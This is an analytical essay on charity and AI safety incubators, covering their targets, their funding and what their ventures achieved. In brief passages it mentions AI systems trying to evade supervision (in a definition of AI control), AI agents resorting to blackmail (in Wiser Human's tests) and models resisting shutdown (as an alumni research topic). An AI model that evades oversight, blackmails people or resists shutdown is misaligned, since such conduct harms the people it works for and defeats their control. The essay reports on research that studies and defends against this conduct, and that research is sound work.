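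Forecasts can also be far off. In 2023 the team behind Kaya Guides, which treats depression in India, estimated that the charity could be 45 times as cost-effective as giving people cash, and that helping one more person might eventually cost as little as $3.93. Two years later, in an update published by Ambitious Impact, Kaya Guides reported a cost of about $140 per person and a benefit of 6 WELLBYs per $1,000. A WELLBY is a one-point rise in one person's life satisfaction, on a ten-point scale, for a year. This result is described in the update as "0.7× more cost-effective" than cash, but at the update's conversion rate, 45 WELLBYs per $1,000 is about five times the value of cash, so 6 would make the charity only 0.7 times as cost-effective as cash. The treatment seemed to work about as well as in earlier trials. Kaya Guides hoped to cut the cost to $25 per person by the end of 2026.

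### What outsiders have concluded

By March 2025, GiveWell had funded nine of these charities, almost 20% of the total, according to Charity Entrepreneurship's annual accounts (2025). Fortify Health, which works with flour mills in India, received $10 million in three grants, and the vaccination charity Suvita received $3.3 million (Charity Entrepreneurship's *Our Track Record*). Ansh later received nearly $2 million to expand its work teaching skin-to-skin care for premature babies in Indian hospitals.

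The 20% shouldn't be read as a correction of the 40%, because GiveWell doesn't fund animal charities or careers advice. If a third of the incubator's charities were outside its remit, the nine would be about 29% of the rest. But a GiveWell grant doesn't always mean that GiveWell has judged a charity's results to be good. In March 2023 it recommended $500,000 for a randomised trial of Family Empowerment Media's radio campaigns about contraception in Nigeria. It had not evaluated the charity in depth, but thought that the work could be highly cost-effective and that the trial would be informative. The charity's pilot had coincided with a 75% rise in contraceptive use in the region, but this doesn't prove that the broadcasts caused the rise.

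Other outside evaluators were more definite. Founders Pledge estimated that Family Empowerment Media's work could be 26 times as cost-effective as cash transfers, above the team's own estimate of 22. Charity Entrepreneurship also quotes a 2023 report in which Rethink Priorities was confident that the charity beats cash transfers. Animal Charity Evaluators rated the Fish Welfare Initiative's cost-effectiveness as high to very high.

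Several of the charities look very good to people outside the incubator, but nobody has independently confirmed that 40% of them do. Giving What We Can's *AIM* says that, to its knowledge, no impact-focused evaluator has directly evaluated the incubation programme. Some of the outsiders also have ties to AIM. Founders Pledge gave it about £287,000 in the year to March 2025. Good Ventures, long the main funder of the grants Coefficient Giving recommends, supplied 45% of AIM's income that year.

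Closures have been somewhat more common than the incubator expected. In 2023 it thought that about 20% of its charities would eventually shut down, but Kagel says about 25% close within two years. She would be happy with a higher figure, because she thinks the real failures are organisations that carry on for too long with middling results. The interviewer refers to over 50 charities that are "still active", which can't be right if the incubator has launched only a little over 50 and some have closed.

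Kagel distinguishes ventures that fail because of the idea, such as the Maternal Health Initiative, from those that fail because of the team, often because the co-founders fall out. Her staff now try to bring out disagreements between potential co-founders earlier in the programme.

A few charities may account for most of the good. The Lead Exposure Elimination Project, which began in 2020, persuades governments to restrict lead in paint. It secured its first policy change, in Malawi, after eight months. By 2026 it was working with more than 40 governments to protect an estimated 50 million children. If that estimate is even roughly right, the project's impact matters more than whether 20% or 40% of the charities are good.

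### What carries over to existential risk

Most of these charities deliver something researchers have already tested, and, unlike most existential risk ventures, they can soon measure whether it is working. For example, in a pilot in the Philippines, Healthy Futures Global raised the share of pregnant women tested for syphilis from 14% to over 96%, and the government then decided to extend testing across the country.

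The lead project is a closer parallel to existential risk work because it depends on persuading officials, but anyone can buy a tin of paint and measure the lead in it. A group that persuades a government to regulate dangerous research could find out whether laboratories obey the rules, but not whether the rules prevented a pandemic.

Charity Entrepreneurship tried to work closer to catastrophic risk. After researching health security in 2022, it offered founders two ideas from the field for its July and August 2023 programme. One was to lobby for better "pull" funding, which rewards companies for developing new antimicrobial drugs. The other was to promote academic guidelines that restrict dual-use research, meaning research that could do serious harm as well as good. The programme's other ideas included rehydration salts for children and a more reliable supply of contraceptives.

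This work seems to have produced few visible results. A 2024 community profile lists biosecurity among Ambitious Impact's main areas, but the successes Kagel highlighted in 2026 were in newborn care and lead exposure. The nine charities the programme launched in the year to March 2025 work on problems such as road safety, hospital oxygen, crime and farmed fish. The incubator's record therefore provides almost no direct evidence of whether its method produces good existential risk ventures.

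Its methods for training founders and matching partners could still be useful. Its readiness to close charities will be harder to copy, because the Maternal Health Initiative closed after collecting the kind of data that most existential risk ventures can't collect.

Ambitious Impact is also changing its method for the round that starts in February 2027, which covers only animal charities. It will give founders a problem instead of a narrowly specified idea, then fund three months of exploration before they pitch for money. This makes the incubator more relevant to AI safety, where founders usually have to work out a solution in much the same way. If the animal founders do well, that will be some evidence that an incubator can help people who arrive without a tested intervention.

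### Founding to Give

AIM also tried to help people who wanted to start companies and give away much of what they earned. The first cohort of its 12-week Founding to Give programme, which ran from January to April 2025, started 11 companies. They worked in areas such as dental insurance, property management and tools for documenting computer code, so any effect on existential risk would have had to come mainly from donations.

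In a 2026 retrospective, AIM reported that two cohorts had attracted over 3,000 applications. It accepted 38 founders, who launched 24 startups. The founders pledged half of whatever they made from selling their companies. Several went on to well-known programmes such as Y Combinator and Entrepreneur First. AIM was surprised by how strong the applicants were, but it decided not to run another cohort.

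The main reason was that AIM wanted to concentrate on nonprofits. The best versions of the programme would have needed different founders, contacts and methods. AIM also concluded that a single broad programme was the wrong design, because founders with similar interests were less likely to meet a suitable partner in it.

AIM now thinks a programme for founders who want to donate should start hundreds of companies a year, be based somewhere like San Francisco and aim for very large sales. If one startup in 100 earns its founders a fortune, a programme with 24 startups has only a 21% chance of producing one, compared with 95% for a programme with 300. AIM warns that the people best suited to this path often give up something valuable to take it. It also thinks AI has made software companies' results even less predictable.

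AIM became more optimistic about companies that do good through what they sell, but found them mostly in a few areas where profit and benefit overlap: biotechnology, health, emerging markets, climate and recruitment. For example, where many people have health insurance, a company can make money by keeping patients from returning to hospital. AIM did not list AI safety among these areas. The organisers of Surplus, a new incubator for companies, said they would specialise in software, including AI tools that help people reason, and offer $100,000 in seed funding.

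In its accounts for the year to March 2025, AIM said that the first cohort "significantly exceeded expectations" because it produced 11 companies. That number could not show whether the programme would pay for itself, because a pledge to donate after selling a company may take a decade to produce any money.

### The Longtermist Entrepreneurship Project

The Longtermist Entrepreneurship Project was earlier and much smaller. Jade Leung, Ben Clifford and Rebecca Kagan ran it from April 2020 to May 2021. Open Philanthropy gave it $180,000 to start and $500,000 more in September 2020, and the Long-Term Future Fund set aside $200,000 for founders, most of which went unused. The project spent about $300,000 in all and took about two years of full-time staff work.

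Its largest experiment was the autumn 2020 fellowship, which cost roughly $80,000 ($50,000 for staff time and $30,000 for the fellows' stipends). One of the ten fellows dropped out, and the other nine worked an average of 16 hours a week for ten weeks, or about 1,440 hours in total. Staff and advisers spent about 1,300 hours on the programme, nearly an hour for every hour the fellows worked.

Three of the seven groups that could pitch for money received offers. Only Josh Jacobson, who was researching protection from hazards such as earthquakes and nuclear war, accepted. A team that had explored ways to build up the effective altruism community preferred jobs that would help their careers, and the third recipient found work in a related area.

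The fellows liked the programme. The leaders thought it had shown that people could make progress on ideas in their spare time, but admitted that it fell short of their aims. They had made it part-time so that people could join at short notice and the team could test other approaches alongside it. If they had run it again, they would probably have tried a full-time version, perhaps with a theme, ideas that staff had already checked, or more senior fellows.

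The case for continuing Leung's advice to three young organisations was even weaker. She thought most of the discussions would have happened anyway, and she knew of few promising ventures that couldn't find help elsewhere. The three teams showed less interest in coaching, hiring help or introductions to mentors than in strategy sessions, which suggested that they were managing well enough. One-to-one advice also takes about as much work for the tenth organisation as for the first. The team concluded that future programmes should create organisations instead of advising existing ones.

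The project closed mainly because its three leaders left. One took an unexpected job in autumn 2020 that seemed likely to do more good, another went to graduate school, and the third didn't want to run the project alone. One of them also doubted the project's value. The leaders acknowledged that some or all of them might have stayed if the work had seemed more promising.

A year and one cohort are enough to show that enthusiastic participants and a willing funder aren't sufficient, but too little to show that incubating this kind of venture can't work. Looking back, the leaders weren't sure they had the right background, and thought a successor would need people who had founded organisations, advised other founders and knew the relevant field well.

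### Whether longtermism needed a Y Combinator

People often told the project's leaders that longtermism needed its own version of Y Combinator. The leaders disagreed for four reasons:

- Ordinary startup programmes could draw on tens of thousands of entrepreneurs, but there were only hundreds of possible longtermist ones.
- Fewer than 20 longtermist startups existed, so a programme that picked the best existing teams would have little to choose from.
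- A founder of an ordinary startup can find an idea by trying products on customers. A longtermist founder needs research and has to think about consequences far in the future.
- A failed longtermist project could do far more harm than a failed startup.

They preferred specialised programmes, each run by people who knew one field.

The critic who thought the project was too worried about harm also challenged this argument. The critic wrote that Y Combinator had started with a smaller pool of founders too, and that a good programme can enlarge the pool. The critic imagined mixing the two cultures so that longtermists would learn to try things out early instead of planning and talking for so long. Leung replied that the size of the pool concerned her less than the difficulty of thinking of longtermist ideas that a founder could build, test on customers and then expand. Another commenter, who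 had seen many people propose donation apps, thought founders mostly needed help coming up with better ideas.

The critic was right that the number of founders could grow. By November 2025, Ryan Kidd had counted about 150 organisations that promote AI safety, compared with a 2021 figure of fewer than 20 startups. The two counts use different definitions, but that alone can't explain such a large increase. Founding to Give also attracted experienced entrepreneurs to an altruistic programme, although most of them didn't have to learn a difficult new field.

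However, most of this growth didn't come from a programme like Y Combinator. METR grew out of a research centre, and Marius Hobbhahn credits MATS with making Apollo possible. Interest in AI also surged after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. The leaders' belief that founders would need to know their field has held up well.

Their claim that there was almost nothing for startup-minded people to build holds up less well now. Companies pay for AI agent testing, monitoring software and insurance standards, so some founders can get quick feedback from customers. An accelerator for safety companies makes much more sense in 2026 than it did in 2021, but its successes would be weak evidence about policy groups or pandemic preparedness.

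One commenter on the retrospective proposed a different design, in which research organisations would generate ideas and estimate their value, outside consultants would check whether the ideas were practical, and the programme would then recruit co-founders. Rethink Priorities tried a similar approach in 2023, without the consultants.

### Rethink Priorities' existential security team

Rethink Priorities created the team in early 2022, under Linch Zhang, to find "megaprojects" that could absorb large amounts of money and many people. FTX, which was expected to provide much of that money, collapsed in November. Snodin (2023) explains that the team then stopped focusing on size. Most of its best ideas had turned out not to be very large anyway.

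In spring 2023 the team planned to spend 65% of its time helping new ventures and most of the rest researching strategy. At first it was open to ventures addressing any existential risk, but it soon narrowed its incubation work to AI, because public concern seemed to have made progress easier there.

From April to December, Rethink Priorities put about 2.5 years of full-time work into incubating AI projects. The team had hoped to launch one venture by the end of October, but later expected to do so in early January 2024, with about $65,000 in starting funds. The venture would prepare university students worried about extreme risks from AI for careers in American policy. Snodin didn't name it, so it is hard to find out what became of it. He also said that a project the team ran itself from June had a positive effect on AI advocacy, but gave no details.

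The team claimed a longer record on its web page, which listed Condor Camp, Successif, Epoch and ERA as projects that Rethink Priorities had experience of "launching and/or supporting", a phrase that covers very different contributions. Condor Camp has the clearest link to the team, since it grew out of a team member's research. A co-founder of Successif (originally EA Pathfinder) was also on the team, but had helped to start it before the 2023 incubation work. Fiscal sponsorship may have helped Epoch a lot when it was new, but Epoch's later reputation isn't evidence that the team was good at finding ideas or founders.

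Snodin estimated that five similar people working full-time could launch about two ventures a year, or one per 2.5 person-years. He called the estimate very rough, and it rests on a single launch. The Longtermist Entrepreneurship Project used about two years of staff work and funded one fellow. AIM started 25 organisations in the year to March 2025, counting charities, companies and fundraising groups. It spent £3.95 million in total, or about £158,000 per organisation. Larger programmes can spread the cost of research and recruitment over many founders, and global health may have more ideas that are ready to use.

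At the end of 2023 the team stopped looking for outside founders by default. Snodin gave three main reasons:

- Money was scarcer than he had expected, even after the collapse of FTX. Funders weren't sure that the field's main problem was a lack of new projects, and they doubted that his team was especially good at finding founders.
- AI projects were hard for generalists to incubate. They seldom had a product or quick feedback, and a founder who lacked knowledge or motivation could do harm.
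- The pool of founders seemed somewhat weaker than he had hoped.

The team was also fairly junior, with one to five years of experience in existential risk work. Snodin advised anyone who wanted to start an incubator to consider founding something else first. He noticed that several promising, well-connected founders had asked the team for help unprompted. In Leung's experience in 2020, by contrast, the best young organisations seemed to be finding enough support. There may have been more such founders by 2023, or less money for them.

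One commenter on Snodin's reflections thought that AI projects usually do better inside an existing group, which already has staff, contacts and a reputation. Rethink Priorities' experience gives this view some support. *Introducing the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy* announced that Rethink Priorities had launched IAPS, a think tank that was still operating in 2026. IAPS grew out of Rethink Priorities' existing work on AI governance, so it didn't need an outside founder.

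Snodin expected funding for this kind of work to improve within one or two years, and he was about right. Open Philanthropy's large call for AI safety research in early 2025 was open to new organisations, and by then Catalyze Impact had already run its pilot.

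## What have the AI safety incubators produced since 2024?

Catalyze Impact is the easiest of these incubators to judge because it set targets about a year before its pilot. It aimed to have 30% of ventures raise over $1 million within a year, four papers appear at leading conferences within two years, and three in five participants still have a co-founder after four months.

Catalyze chose these targets for a three-month programme costing $635,000. By spring 2024 it had raised about $130,000, half the minimum it had set for a reduced version. It ran an adjusted programme that winter and reports that more than 200 people applied and the programme produced 11 organisations.

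### The 11 organisations

The organisations that Catalyze Impact introduced after the pilot had very different plans:

- Luthien, Wiser Human and Anchor Research worked on testing or restraining AI agents. Anchor wanted to know whether agents keep to their goals when they run for days or weeks.
- Lyra Research and a company that had not yet announced its name both wanted AI agents to do safety research.
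- TamperSec was building a box for AI hardware that erases a secret key if someone interferes with the chips.
- More Light protects people inside AI companies who report wrongdoing, and the AI Leadership Collective planned a fellowship for safety-minded employees of those companies.
- Aintelope, Live Theory and Netholabs had more speculative research plans. Netholabs records the brains of mice as a step towards emulating a whole brain on a computer.

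Some of these have a much clearer path to lowering existential risk than others. Governments could use TamperSec's box to check whether a rival was keeping to a treaty on AI chips. Netholabs would first have to make enormous scientific progress, and do so quickly if advanced AI is only a few years away.

Catalyze didn't start all 11. TamperSec's founder, Jonathan Happel, had been working on it full-time since September 2024, two months before the programme began.

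### How the pilot did against its targets

To meet the funding target, four of the 11 organisations had to pass $1 million. In 2025 Catalyze gave funding figures for three it considered promising: nearly $190,000 for Luthien, $110,000 for Coordinal Research and $15,000 for Wiser Human. These were early figures, but the sums the organisations first asked for suggest that the target was never realistic. Ten of them named a sum, and only TamperSec asked for more than $1 million. Even if all 11 had received what they asked for, at most two would have passed $1 million: TamperSec and possibly Netholabs, which didn't name a sum.

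Catalyze's donors weren't aiming that high either. Catalyze Impact's *AI safety seed funding network join as a donor or investor* describes first grants of around $50,000 to $300,000. A small research group can do useful work with that, so missing the target is better evidence that the target was too high than that the ventures are weak.

The two-year period for conference papers runs until early 2027. Wiser Human has released a preprint, which counts towards the four papers only if a leading conference accepts it.

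The co-founder target is the hardest to judge. Catalyze's introductions name 16 founders, nine of whom had a partner. Two of the other seven, Ronak Mehta of Lyra and Jacques Thibodeau of the unnamed company, built Coordinal together and were still partners four months after the programme. That makes 11 out of 16, or 69%, which would beat the 60% target. But some of the pairs may have met before the programme, and the 16 leave out any participants who didn't found anything, so the true figure is probably lower. Mehta and Thibodeau also separated later that year, so four months was too short a test.

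Participants estimated that the programme had brought their founding forward by about 11 months on average. Catalyze later reported that it had "either enabled the founding of their organization" or sped up their progress by that much. Participants who would never have founded an organisation without the programme can't give a number of months, so the average may exclude them. Catalyze's reports don't give how many participants answered, the range of their answers, or what the unsuccessful applicants went on to do.

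At the end of the online phase, 66% of participants said their time had been at least three times as valuable as what they would otherwise have done, compared with 85% at the end of the London phase. Meeting in person may well have been more useful, but people who thought little of the first phase were also less likely to stay for the second.

### Luthien and Wiser Human

AI control is a set of methods for using an AI system safely even if it is trying to evade supervision. Jai Dhyani, a former machine-learning engineer at Meta, founded Luthien to turn these methods into a working product. He started with everyday problems, such as coding assistants that occasionally misbehave, because he hoped to solve the practical difficulties before the stakes became high.

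Dhyani put his funding at about $200,000, including a one-off grant of $150,000 from the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund and $30,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Catalyze credits nearly $190,000 to its own circle of donors, so most of that must be the same money. Catalyze may have introduced him to these funders. But Dhyani had already been a MATS fellow and helped write RE-Bench, a well-known METR benchmark, so the funders might have backed him anyway.

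Dhyani named two likely ways for Luthien to fail. Control might take too much of users' money, time and effort, or the lessons from everyday problems might not carry over to dangerous ones. According to Luthien's *Developing AI Control for Immediate Real-World Use*, by April 2026 he had handed the software to a separate company, Luthien PBC, run by Scott Wofford. He then started Separatrix, which studies how to make AI systems and people more likely to cooperate. He writes in *Creating conditions for cooperative strategies to dominate adversarial ones among near-future AIs* that his experience with the control software motivated much of the new research.

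It is unclear whether Luthien counts as a surviving venture. A company maintains its software, which is free to use, but its founder, Dhyani, has moved on. He received about $170,000 for Luthien through Manifund and about $205,000 for Separatrix. If Catalyze helped him become a founder, the programme also deserves some credit for Separatrix, but a count of surviving ventures would miss that.

Wiser Human's founders, Francesca Gomez and Sebastien Ben M'Barek, both have experience managing digital risk. They started it during the programme, in January 2025, according to Wiser Human's *Expression of Interest*. Their first project tested whether safeguards adapted from those companies use against disloyal employees can steer AI agents away from harmful strategies, such as blackmail, and towards reporting the problem.

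Wiser Human spent its whole project grant on computing, mainly to run 60,000 tests. The preprint discusses how to design a channel for agents to use when their task conflicts with their rules. Wiser Human's *Develop technical framework for human control mechanisms for agentic AI systems* also links to the code, so other researchers can check and reuse the work. This is a respectable result for a venture that asked for $400,000 and got $15,000 from Catalyze's donors. The safeguards can't lower any risk unless a developer adopts them.

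### Coordinal Research

Mehta had a machine-learning job and had just finished a MATS fellowship when he applied to Catalyze in autumn 2024. Catalyze influenced his venture before admitting him, because he compared possible projects in a weighted factor model as part of his application. The comparison led him to automating safety research, an idea he hadn't seriously considered.

Mehta separated from his first partner in late January 2025 and began working with Thibodeau, who had much the same plan. They wanted a researcher to be able to request a repeat of a published experiment with one change and receive the results, a report and a record of what the AI agents had done. Mehta said in 2025 that he could not imagine Coordinal existing without Catalyze.

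Their grant applications failed. In April, someone at a co-working space put them back in touch with an investor who had turned them both down when they pitched at Catalyze. Mehta spent about three hours on one email, and the investor agreed to put in money. With some help from others, Coordinal raised $125,000. It used a SAFE with a most-favoured-nation clause, which lets the investor claim any better terms a later investor gets. Catalyze reported $110,000 from members of its donor circle. Catalyze first introduced them to the investor, but the investment needed a second introduction.

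More than half of the money went on computing and contractors. The rest was not enough to pay two salaries in the San Francisco area for more than six months. Mehta and Thibodeau ended their partnership in October. Mehta started again with another partner in November, and that partnership ended in late January 2026. He thinks both splits were right and should have happened sooner.

Mehta then made a last attempt to show that the system worked. RE-Bench gives AI agents seven research engineering tasks and scores them so that 0 is the starting solution and 1 matches an expert's reference solution. In a month, with about $30,000 of computing, he raised his average score from 0.547 to 1.624. The agents did much better than the reference solution on three of the seven tasks. If the other four averaged 1, those three averaged about 2.5, so a few very high scores account for much of the result.

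The figures are Mehta's own and leave out outliers. He also ran the full set of tasks about 17 times while he improved the system, so some of the gain may come from tuning it to these tasks. The improvement is still impressive, because the underlying model was Claude Sonnet 4, from May 2025. But by the time he described the work in May 2026, newer models could match or beat his results.

The other half of the attempt was an app meant for anyone to use. Mehta showed it to a friend, who couldn't work out the interface.

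Coefficient Giving was interested in a group that would automate the replication of research, and asked him for a budget. He proposed $1 million for a year, including pay for three engineers or researchers, money for contractors, and $250,000 for computing. He says Coefficient Giving declined in April because he didn't have enough research experience. Coordinal is now dormant.

The case supports Catalyze's claim that it can help people start organisations. Catalyze gave Mehta training, contacts and a reason to look for an idea. Thibodeau was in the same cohort, though the two might have met anyway, since both were MATS graduates working on the same problem. But if Mehta is right that Coordinal would not have existed without Catalyze, then the programme is also partly responsible for the year and a half or so he spent on Coordinal, often alone and partly at his own expense, when he could have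 worked for an established group. An incubator that takes credit for its founders' successes should also account for this time.

Mehta thinks a small grant may do more harm than good if it supports founders without paying for their work. This is a fair criticism of how funders treat new ventures. But his best evidence cost about $30,000 in computing, and he wishes he had produced it six to ten months earlier. The $125,000 might have paid for a quick test of the system, though not for a company with a product, two salaries and constant fundraising.

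Mehta's experience also shows why funders should be careful with applicants' estimates. He refused to estimate how much Coordinal would reduce existential risk because he thought the number would be meaningless, but he now thinks he probably should have made one up.

The idea may have been the biggest problem. AI companies want good research tools for their own work and have far more engineers. Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, overtook an early version of Mehta's software, and another of his tools is now more or less a built-in feature. With $1 million he could have moved faster, but he would still have been competing with companies that were building the same things. Such competition is much less of a worry for a venture that checks AI companies from outside.

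### Seldon and BlueDot

Seldon Labs can cite more investment, but it claims direct responsibility for only $565,000, less than 6% of the $10 million or more that its first companies raised. It may also have influenced other investment, including Workshop Labs' funding round.

Esben Kran thinks Seldon's counterfactual impact was far higher than an equivalent nonprofit accelerator's, because the companies can have large effects later. But he says Seldon did less to change the companies' strategies, since the founders had strong and usually good opinions. Hallen and colleagues found that ordinary accelerators helped mainly by talking founders out of poor ideas. If Seldon did less of this, the $10 million probably reflects its choice of companies more than its advice.

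Kran also says that Seldon helped companies move to more viable business models. Such a change could keep a useful company in business, or it could shift the company's work towards whatever customers will pay for.

None of the seven participants in BlueDot's first Incubator Week paired up, but BlueDot gave a £50,000 grant to one participant's startup, Exona, which prices the risk of AI models. Within about a month, Exona had raised more money and was hiring. This is one of the clearest contributions by any of these programmes because BlueDot itself supplied early money, though Exona's founder might have found it elsewhere.

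BlueDot now reports 50 past participants and more than $10 million in outside funding. That averages more than $200,000 per participant, but BlueDot doesn't say how many organisations share the money, so one company could have raised most of it. It lists alumni who work on whether AI models resist being shut down, on failures that appear when AI agents interact, and on finding undeclared computing power so that countries can verify a treaty.

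The programme's speed is probably valuable in itself. BlueDot can make a grant of up to $200,000 within two weeks, while a round at the Survival and Flourishing Fund takes at least six months. A pair of friends with jobs can test an idea for five days and have enough money to resign by the end of the month. But BlueDot looks for pairs who are ready to leave their jobs, and some of them would have founded something anyway.

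### Other programmes

Constellation's January 2027 cohort has no results yet. Constellation expects founders to have already tested their plans, often in other programmes. It can introduce teams that arrive without funding to grantmakers that give $250,000 or more.

The investment firm Fifty Years runs 5050, a programme that trains scientists and engineers to become founders. According to the firm's *Build an Aligned AI Future*, it has helped launch 78 companies, but that figure covers every field, and the AI safety track is newer. Mehta joined that track in September 2025. He says everyone in the AI safety group learned that attracting strong investment required massive sacrifices in their safety aims, because investors would mostly fund security software. This is one founder's impression, but he had seen several teams face the same choice.

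TamperSec went through def/acc, a programme run by Entrepreneur First, which backs people before they have a company. Def/acc is short for defensive acceleration, the idea of speeding up technologies that protect people.

Halcyon Futures is a combined nonprofit and investment fund that makes grants, invests in companies and helps start new projects. Its founder is Mike McCormick. Rethink Priorities once hoped to supply plans to his group of would-be founders. *Founder Toolkit*, a directory for AI safety founders, credits Halcyon with helping to launch Goodfire and Transluce. Goodfire is a company that studies what happens inside AI models, and Transluce is a nonprofit that builds tools for examining them.

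These are probably the best-known ventures connected with any of the programmes here. But "helping to launch" can mean anything from making an introduction to providing the first funding. Transluce's founders included Jacob Steinhardt, a Berkeley professor with a strong reputation in the field, who could probably have found support without Halcyon.

| Programme | What founders get | Reported scale and results |
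|---|---|---|
| Catalyze Impact | Co-founder search, mentors, pitches to donors | 11 organisations; about $315,000 for three of them |
| Seldon Labs | Investment, advice, introductions to customers | First batch raised over $10 million; 5–10 teams planned for the second |
| BlueDot's Incubator Week | Five days of testing an idea, grants of up to $200,000 | 50 participants; over $10 million in outside funding |
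| Constellation's Founders Residency | Six months of desks, advice and introductions | 3–6 teams; next cohort starts in January 2027 |
| Fifty Years' 5050 | Training for scientists and engineers | 78 companies in all fields |
| Entrepreneur First's def/acc | Help with starting a protective technology company | Ventures include TamperSec |
| Halcyon Futures | Grants, investment, help with launching | Ventures include Goodfire and Transluce |

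More programmes are being set up. Manifund and Lightcone (the organisation behind LessWrong) scheduled their 12-week programme, Surplus, to begin in Berkeley in July 2026. Its organisers expect the foundation that controls OpenAI, and people who made money at Anthropic, to give away huge sums, and they think charities will spend some of this on services from companies. Talos Network is testing an incubator for AI policy organisations in Europe, a kind of venture that most investors would have no reason to fund.

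### One venture on several lists

Adding up these programmes' results would count some ventures more than once. TamperSec lists Catalyze, def/acc, the talent programme Impact Academy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund as supporters. Coordinal went through both Catalyze and 5050, and both of its founders came from MATS. Dhyani's venture is also on the University of Washington's list of startups, according to CoMotion's *Luthien*. Lucid Computing was in Seldon's first batch and in the portfolio of Geoff Ralston's investment fund.

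This is normal for young organisations, and each programme may have helped in a different way. But if TamperSec succeeds, four organisations could all cite it to donors. Ryan Kidd saw this problem when he made an early grant to Catalyze. He expected many of its participants to come from MATS, which he helps run, and disclosed that funders may judge MATS by what its alumni achieve.

The overlap is likely to grow, because Constellation lets residents take part in other programmes and Coefficient Giving plans to hold pitch days and workshops with partner organisations for Project Tailwind. A programme could make its claims easier to interpret by publishing a short record for each venture of what existed when the founders arrived, what other help they had, and which money came through the programme's introductions.

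### Whether the ventures have changed anything

These programmes can clearly help create organisations and find their first funding. Wiser Human began inside Catalyze's programme, and Exona got a grant from BlueDot. There is much less evidence that the new organisations have changed what AI companies or governments do. The best evidence is that xAI and Anthropic signed contracts with some of Seldon's companies. These contracts show that the developers wanted the work, but not that it led them to make safer decisions.

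It is still early, but METR's early work on company safety policies suggests that a venture can have influence within two years. None of the results from Catalyze, Seldon or BlueDot is comparable so far. Early funding can also be a poor predictor of which ventures will last. Among the ventures that Catalyze chose as promising examples in 2025, Coordinal stopped work despite having raised more than seven times as much from Catalyze's donors as Wiser Human, which did not stop.

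Biosecurity offers even less evidence. BlueDot accepts people from that field, but the alumni projects it describes are all about AI. Charity Entrepreneurship's attempt in 2023 produced few visible results, and SecureBio's detection programme began in a university research group rather than an incubator. A new detection or vaccine venture needs laboratories, samples and specialist staff, which a week in an office or a few months of mentoring can't supply.
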